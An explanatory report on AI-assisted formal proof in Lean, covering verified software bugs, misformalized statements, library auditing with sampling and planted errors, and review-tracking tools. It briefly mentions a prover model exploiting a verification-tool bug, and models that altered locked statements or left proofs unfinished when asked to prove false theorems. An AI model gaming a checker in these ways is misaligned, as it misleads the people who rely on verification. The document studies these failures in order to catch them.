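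These warnings need much more human work than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. Anthropic had to match only the final statement, but Google DeepMind can show that a paper contains an error only with a faithful translation of the paper. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a faithful translation must match the paper's definitions and proofs as well as its theorems.

### Tests of verified software

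Researchers can test verified software more directly than theorems, by running it and looking for wrong behaviour. The compiler CompCert comes with a Coq proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original C program should. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared the results of running the compiled programs. If one compiler's result differs from the rest, that compiler probably has a bug.

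"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to compiler developers. About six processor-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the verified part of CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, while every other compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning. The testing did find wrong-code errors in the front end of an early CompCert version, which had no proof at the time.

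They also found that CompCert's formal description of a processor was incomplete. Some instructions have room for only a 16-bit number, but the description omitted this limit. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but CompCert could still produce a number too large for the real one. The assembler, the program that handles the next step, rejected the result.

Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs through testing and code review:

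| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and storage | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. Many arose because the proofs made false assumptions about the surrounding software, such as how it would behave after a crash while saving data. But Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are normally hard to get right.

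The two studies agree. CompCert has few connections to the outside world because it reads one file and writes another, whereas a distributed system has to deal with networks, disks and restarts. A theorem has even fewer connections than a compiler, so the 11 bugs in connecting code have no close counterpart in mathematics except in the software that builds and exports a proof. The three specification bugs correspond to misformalization, and the two tool bugs resemble the front-end bug that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited.

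### Where the remaining errors are

The mathematical projects differ greatly in size, and the AI-led ones took far less time. The line counts for the odd order theorem and the Kepler conjecture include only proof scripts, as *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* reports them:

| Formalized result | Effort | Problems in the written proof | Change to the theorem |
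|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | About five years | None serious | None |
| Odd order theorem | Six years; over 150,000 lines | None serious | None |
| Kepler conjecture | Eleven years; over 500,000 lines | A list of errata | None |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | About a year and a half | An overlooked infimum | None |
| Morse lemma | Part of a larger Isabelle project | A gap in the main proof | None to the form of the bound |
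| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days; 13.4 million lines | None reported | None |
| Test behind MIP\* = RE | 63 days; 126,367 lines | Wrong conditions and error bounds | Two conditions tightened |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | No written proof to compare | None |

Formalization seems especially good at catching missed edge cases, such as k = 0 or a minimum that a function never reaches. Readers tend to skip these because the main idea still works, but a proof that omits one won't pass the kernel's check. Formalization also catches errors in long chains of estimates, such as the coefficient of 40.

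Most of the errors that people have found after formalization are outside the checked proof, in statements, definitions, assumptions and supporting software. The kernel bugs of summer 2026 are an important exception, but people found those by searching for them, and none of the projects in the table turned out to depend on one.

As proving gets easier, wrong statements make up a larger share of the remaining errors. In early December 2026, headlines reported 2,616 solutions from Left to Solve, a website that invites people to point AI agents at 45,232 open problems. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) objects that thousands of the machine-accepted submissions still needed someone to judge them, and that many had already turned out to address the wrong question. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a read-only agent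 whose sole job is to check the target statements before other agents start proving them.

### Which proofs people choose to formalize

The proofs in the table aren't a random sample, so the results could be biased in either direction. Famous theorems have had many careful readers, so formalizing them should reveal fewer errors than formalizing ordinary papers. But Hales and Scholze wanted formal proofs because there were doubts about the existing ones, and the earlier gap made the test behind MIP\* = RE an attractive target, so those proofs may have had more errors than usual.

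People tend to formalize the best available version of a proof. Gonthier worked from a simplified proof of the four-colour theorem and from two later books on the odd order theorem, and Hales reorganized his own argument during Flyspeck. These projects confirmed the theorems but didn't test every step of the original papers.

Unfinished projects are harder to count, because people may set aside a formalization that is stopped by a gap without publishing anything. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers have a serious flaw, and that AI agents finish formalizing 60% of the sound papers but only 10% of the flawed ones, after repairing them. The finished collection would cover 570 sound papers and 5 flawed ones, so the share of flawed papers in it would be 0.9%, compared with 5% of all the papers.

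AI is widening the range of proofs that get formally checked. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that more than a dozen people in his research community have used AI to formalize their own papers, and that about ten hours of Lean classes were enough for him to check the results with confidence. But authors who do this are probably more careful than average, and they can correct a mistake before anyone else sees it. Computational Complexity notes that people now use Lean to establish who proved a theorem first, which makes new and competitive results more likely to be formalized.

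Google DeepMind's collection is the best available starting point for estimating an error rate because it includes many papers that nobody had singled out as doubtful. Experts could check a random sample of the 1,109 warnings to learn how many are real errors, and a random sample of the papers without warnings to learn how many errors the system missed. They would also need to know which papers the system had tried and failed to formalize.

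## Auditing a growing library and withdrawing errors

Checking a random sample of Google DeepMind's collection could show roughly how many errors it contains, and the same method works for a library that a closed loop is still building. When a wrong entry is found in such a library, later theorems may already use it, so someone also has to work out which of them to recheck.

### Tracing what uses a wrong definition

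Suppose a loop's library again defines "prime" as "odd and greater than 1". It also contains five other entries, all of which Lean has accepted. Together with what each one uses, they form a small dependency graph:

| Entry | What it uses | After someone corrects "prime" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: twin primes are two primes that differ by 2 | "Prime" | Reread it |
| n² + n + 41 is always odd | Nothing affected | Leave it alone |
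| n² + n + 41 is always prime | "Prime" in its statement | Reread it; the claim is now false and its proof fails |
| There are infinitely many pairs of twin primes | "Twin primes" in its statement | Reread it; its proof fails |
| n² + n + 41 is never a power of 2 | "Always prime" in its proof only | Find a new proof; the statement means what it always did |

Under the wrong definition, there are infinitely many pairs of twin primes, because 3 and 5, 5 and 7, 7 and 9 and so on all qualify. Correcting the definition of "prime" turns this easy theorem into the twin prime conjecture, a far harder problem, even though the wording of the statement stays the same. The claim about powers of 2 is still true. Its new proof can use the oddness theorem, because the formula always gives an odd number of at least 41, and the only odd power of 2 is 1.

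When the definition of "prime" changes, people need to reread every entry whose meaning depends on it, directly or through another definition. The proofs that depend on it also need rechecking. Lean's kernel does this when someone rebuilds the library, but Lean doesn't identify the statements that people need to reread. If an old proof still works under the new definition, Lean gives no warning that the theorem's meaning has changed.

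With written proofs, people have to trace how one result depends on another themselves, as OpenAI did when it withdrew two manuscripts that used a faulty construction from a third. In a closed loop, even a complete dependency graph can miss some of an error's influence, because a model can pick up methods from stored proofs without citing them, as Kasaura and colleagues' model did. To withdraw an error fully, a loop would also need a record of which library entries it had put in each prompt or used for training.

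### Keeping a review tied to what the reviewer read

A person's judgement that a statement is faithful can go out of date when someone edits a definition elsewhere. Che and colleagues built ProofPatch to detect this. Their example is a function, clamp, that moves a whole number into a given interval, and a second function, score, that uses clamp to keep a number between 0 and 100.

Suppose someone rewrites clamp so that its answers change only when the lower limit is above the upper one. Every proof in the file still compiles, but ProofPatch sends six of the seven stored reviews back for another look, including those of two theorems about score that never mention clamp. It also blocks the change until someone approves it, because the reviewer had locked the definition of clamp. After rereading the six reviews, the reviewer decides that all their verdicts stand, including one that rejected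 a theorem for an unnecessary assumption.

ProofPatch does this with fingerprints, short codes that a program computes from a longer text. It fingerprints each statement after Lean has expanded the notation and filled in what the text leaves out. It then computes a combined fingerprint:

R(d) = H(F(d), the names and combined fingerprints of everything in the project that d uses),

where F(d) is the fingerprint of the entry d itself and H is a standard function for producing such codes. A change to clamp therefore changes the combined fingerprint of score, and so of every theorem about score. The fingerprints leave out proofs, since the kernel checks those.

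Che and colleagues tested ProofPatch on 229 pairs of successive versions of mathlib files. They pretended that someone had reviewed every theorem in the earlier versions, which made 12,898 reviews, and compared ProofPatch with simpler methods:

| What triggers a new review | Reviews sent back | Sent back needlessly | Wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change in the statement's text | 94 | 54 | 78 |
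| A change in its text or that of anything it names | 308 | 237 | 47 |
| The same, plus changes in surrounding commands | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
| Any change to the file | 12,898 | 12,780 | 0 |
| ProofPatch | 118 | 0 | 0 |

ProofPatch's two zeros are less impressive than they look, because Che and colleagues used the same comparison as ProofPatch to decide which reviews were out of date. At least 26 of the 118 theorems still stated the same facts, but the kernel's quick equality test couldn't detect this. The results for the simpler methods are more informative. Comparing only the text of statements, as someone skimming a list of edits would, missed 78 of the 118.

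A bigger limitation is that each review holds only for particular versions of Lean, mathlib and the project files that the reviewed file imports. If any of these change, ProofPatch invalidates every review in the file. Tau Ceti, a library that AI agents write, checks for a newer version of mathlib every hour. A library like that would keep losing its reviews unless ProofPatch could compare definitions across versions.

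### How much a spot check can establish

Reviewing every theorem in a large library takes too long. Mathlib has more than 270,000 theorems, according to de Moura in *Lean*. At five minutes each, reading their statements once would take over 11 years of full-time work. Reading a sample of 300 would take 25 hours.

Suppose auditors read 300 randomly chosen statements and find no faults. If a share p of the library's statements were faulty, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% that is about 4.9%, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. Finding no faults in n statements gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n at the same confidence. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 statements.

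The calculation assumes that every statement had the same chance of selection. It wouldn't hold for a sample of 30 statements from each of ten files, because one wrong definition can invalidate a whole file without affecting the others. The result applies only to the library as it stood when the auditors drew the sample.

It also assumes that the auditors miss nothing, which is much less plausible. The same clean sample is consistent with a fault rate of up to 1.3% if they notice only three-quarters of faults, and up to about 10% if they notice only a tenth.

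Even an error rate of 1% would mean 2,700 faulty statements in a library of 270,000. That count doesn't measure how much damage each fault does, since one wrong definition may affect thousands of theorems and another none. It would make sense to read all of the most widely used definitions and randomly sample the rest.

### Planting errors to test the auditors

Auditors can be tested by planting errors on purpose, which is one way to measure what they miss. Suppose someone secretly plants 40 errors in a sample, and the auditors catch 30 of them and 12 real ones. They caught 75% of the planted errors. If they caught the same share of the real ones, the sample contained 12 / 0.75 = 16 real errors, and they missed four.

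With only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 87%. That range alone implies about 14 to 20 real errors, without allowing for chance in which ones the auditors noticed. The auditors also must not be able to recognize the planted errors, and someone has to confirm that the 12 other errors they reported are real. In a closed loop, the test should use a separate copy of the library so that nothing gets built on the planted mistakes.

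The most doubtful assumption is that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Che and colleagues' automatic tests caught three of four deliberately included vacuous theorems, but only about 5% of unfaithful statements overall. The tests also correctly flagged about 42 statements that weren't made up for the study. Dividing 42 by the 75% detection rate for the vacuous theorems gives an estimate of 56 unfaithful statements, but the human labels imply roughly 900. Planted errors should therefore resemble mistakes already found in the same library, including true statements about the wrong thing.

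Planted errors can test software as well as people. Che and colleagues altered 50 theorems, mostly to make them false, locked the altered statements and asked a model to prove them. In 200 runs, the model returned 13 files that either changed a locked statement or still contained "sorry", and ProofPatch rejected all 13. By the same calculation as for the 300 statements, catching 13 out of 13 only rules out a miss rate above about 21%. A better reason to trust the lock is that it compares the statements directly instead of relying on a model's opinion.

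### Grading the proof and the statement separately

An audit can find that a proof is complete but its statement is wrong, or that the statement is right but the proof has gaps. A single label such as "verified" hides the difference. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, give each result two grades on the same scale, a technical level for the proof and a credited level that also takes account of the statement:

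| Level | State of the result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary prose only |
| 1 | A Lean statement that compiles, with its proof missing |
| 2 | A finished proof that relies on unfinished results |
| 3 | No gaps anywhere, and only the standard axioms |
| 4 | Up to mathlib's standards and approved by its reviewers |

Unfinished work limits the technical level of everything that depends on it. The credited level is

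credited level = the lowest of (technical level, cap, caps of any unfinished results it depends on).

The credited level is capped at 4 for a faithful statement, 2 for a special case of the intended claim and 0 for a statement that is otherwise weaker. For example, suppose the intended claim is that √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for all a, b ≥ 0. If an AI system proves this only for a, b ≥ 1, the result can reach technical level 3 but gets a credited level of 0.

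The two grades make it easier to see what an error affects. In the earlier library, "n² + n + 41 is always prime" would have a technical level of 3 and a credited level of 0. If someone discovered a "sorry" in the proof of the oddness theorem, that theorem would drop to level 1, and anything that used it could be no higher than level 2.

The formula leaves out the caps of finished helper lemmas because only someone who wants to reuse a helper has to read its statement. The same is true of the helper lemmas in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

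Mickus and Petkevičius graded ten projects on Prove2Me, a website where people and AI agents formalize mathematics together. The projects are about multiplying two n-digit binary numbers in fewer than roughly n log n steps. The website listed 87.9% of the 289 separate entries and five of the ten main goals as proved. Only three of those five proofs establish the full claim, and the other two cover particular tables of numbers.

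Correct theorems may also contribute nothing to the goal. One of the researchers had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash work on an unfinished project, and it produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted. None helped complete any of the missing steps, and two described the wrong arrangement of data. Counting proved theorems would have made this look like rapid progress.

The grades depend on one person's judgement of the statements. Mickus and Petkevičius also relied on the website's report that the proofs had passed. They cite a test of two AI models as auditors in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash called fully formalized were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognized only 52.4% of the properly formalized statements. In a closed loop, GPT-6 Sol's errors would be less harmful, though people would have to review the statements it wrongly rejected.

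### Mathlib and Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti is an experiment in building a large, reusable library entirely with AI. The organizations behind Lean and mathlib are supporting it, and by October 2026 it had already overtaken mathlib in size, according to de Moura:

| | Mathlib | Tau Ceti |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.5 million lines | Over 3 million lines |
| Contributors | More than 750 people | AI agents |
| Review | By people | By AI models, using instructions that people write |
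| Role in relation to the other library | Independent | Builds on mathlib and follows its design choices |

People decide what goes into Tau Ceti by writing plans for each area of mathematics. The review instructions tell the models to look for misformalizations, vacuous statements and difficulties that a contributor has only moved elsewhere, as the agents on the MIP\* = RE project did when they turned missing steps into assumptions. An automatic audit checks axioms, and a contribution can add at most 3,000 lines.

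Tau Ceti's developers accept in their documentation that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They hope to build trust by proving many more theorems with these definitions and connecting them to other parts of mathematics. Their plan is close to the argument of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, except that agents do most of the work mathematicians used to do.

Testing definitions against expected theorems could work well for established mathematics. If a definition of "prime" wrongly excludes 2, for example, an agent will fail to prove that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Mathematicians know that this theorem should hold, so the failure points to the definition. A loop exploring its own new definition has no expected theorems to check against, and could store the opposite result as a discovery.

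The *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists nine other projects that depend on Tau Ceti. The Tau Ceti project asks such projects to use a fixed, audited version, which protects them from sudden changes. But corrections don't reach them until they switch to a newer version, so whoever withdraws an error has to tell them.

Lean Pool avoids much of this problem by keeping an archive of mostly independent projects, so an error in one is unlikely to affect another. The drawback is that projects can't easily build on each other's work, and making that possible is the main reason to have a library.

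### Whether to build quickly or carefully

In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) argues that machines can build only on mathematics that has already been formalized, so the missing foundations are delaying new results. For instance, OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture uses class field theory, which wasn't in mathlib. A Lean version that assumed two theorems from that field took about 33,000 lines. Proving those theorems as well brought the total to 1.2 million.

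Separate projects keep formalizing the same background in incompatible forms. Asher supports Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which would define each concept once and prove each result once. Lichtman estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take around 10 billion lines of Lean. AI systems are already working on parts of this. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of agents turning textbooks into a library.

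A shared library would also make errors easier to withdraw, because people could correct a definition once instead of finding and fixing copies in a dozen projects. Until they corrected it, though, the mistake would affect every project that used it.

Avigad and colleagues also want to formalize nearly all of mathematics, but they think that rushing could do lasting damage. They say formalizing by hand is valuable partly because people notice how to make their definitions more elegant and useful. They also point out that many of the formal versions in OpenAI's October release differ from the written ones in subtle or significant ways. Even Asher agrees that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be hard to build on, because it proves background results only in the special cases it needs.

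The disagreement depends largely on whether people can clean up a hastily built library later. In February 2026, someone asked on the Lean community's chat server whether and how a copy of mathlib would eventually collapse if AI maintained it and kept adding badly written code, but admitted having no coherent argument that it would. The copy might well keep compiling for years, but it could contain a wrong definition all that time without anyone noticing.

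The best compromise seems to be to write proofs quickly but take more time over definitions. Anyone can replace a clumsy proof without affecting the theorems that cite it, as long as the statement stays the same, but changing a definition can affect everything that uses it. The Annals Challenge, one of the projects discussed in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026), formalizes the statements of a leading journal's theorems without proving them, so that people can review the statements before anyone builds on them.

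Keeping unreviewed work separate would also help. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of about 16 million lines based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom Math divides the library into StacksCore, which people have checked against the source, and StacksFrontier, which AI agents wrote and nobody has yet reviewed. Lean checks the proofs in both.

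thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, discusses a more permissive plan by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, who are also among Avigad's co-authors. Their "merely true" library would accept AI-written results without worrying about duplication, generality or documentation. That doesn't contradict their warning about haste, because it would keep such code out of mathlib. But "merely true" would be a risky name for a library with wrong definitions, since its theorems could be true and still not mean what readers thought.

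### Rechecking tens of millions of lines

The time and memory needed for a full recheck depend heavily on what has to run again. According to Asher, a machine with 96 cores takes roughly five and a half hours and more than 150 gigabytes of memory to build the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Running Comparator takes another 15 hours on a single core and up to 300 gigabytes. Sutherland reports that con-leche checks the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in three minutes with only about 50 gigabytes.

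If time, memory and file size grew in proportion to the number of lines, that 96-core machine would take about 176 days to build Lichtman's 10 billion lines. Con-leche could then check the result in about 32 hours, but it would need roughly 30 terabytes of memory, and the exported file would take up about 36 terabytes. Dividing the work among many machines would help with all of this, as would rechecking only what a change affects. De Moura says people in the Lean community are already proposing libraries of over a billion lines.

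Rechecking only the affected parts saves little when someone changes a basic definition, because most of the library may depend on it. Rereading statements is also harder to speed up than rechecking proofs by computer. If a correction affected the meaning of a million statements, one person working full time would need about 40 years to reread them at five minutes each. Auditors could instead read a random sample. If they found no faults in 300 statements, they could be 95% confident that the fault rate was below about 1%, but that would still allow up to 10,000 faulty statements.
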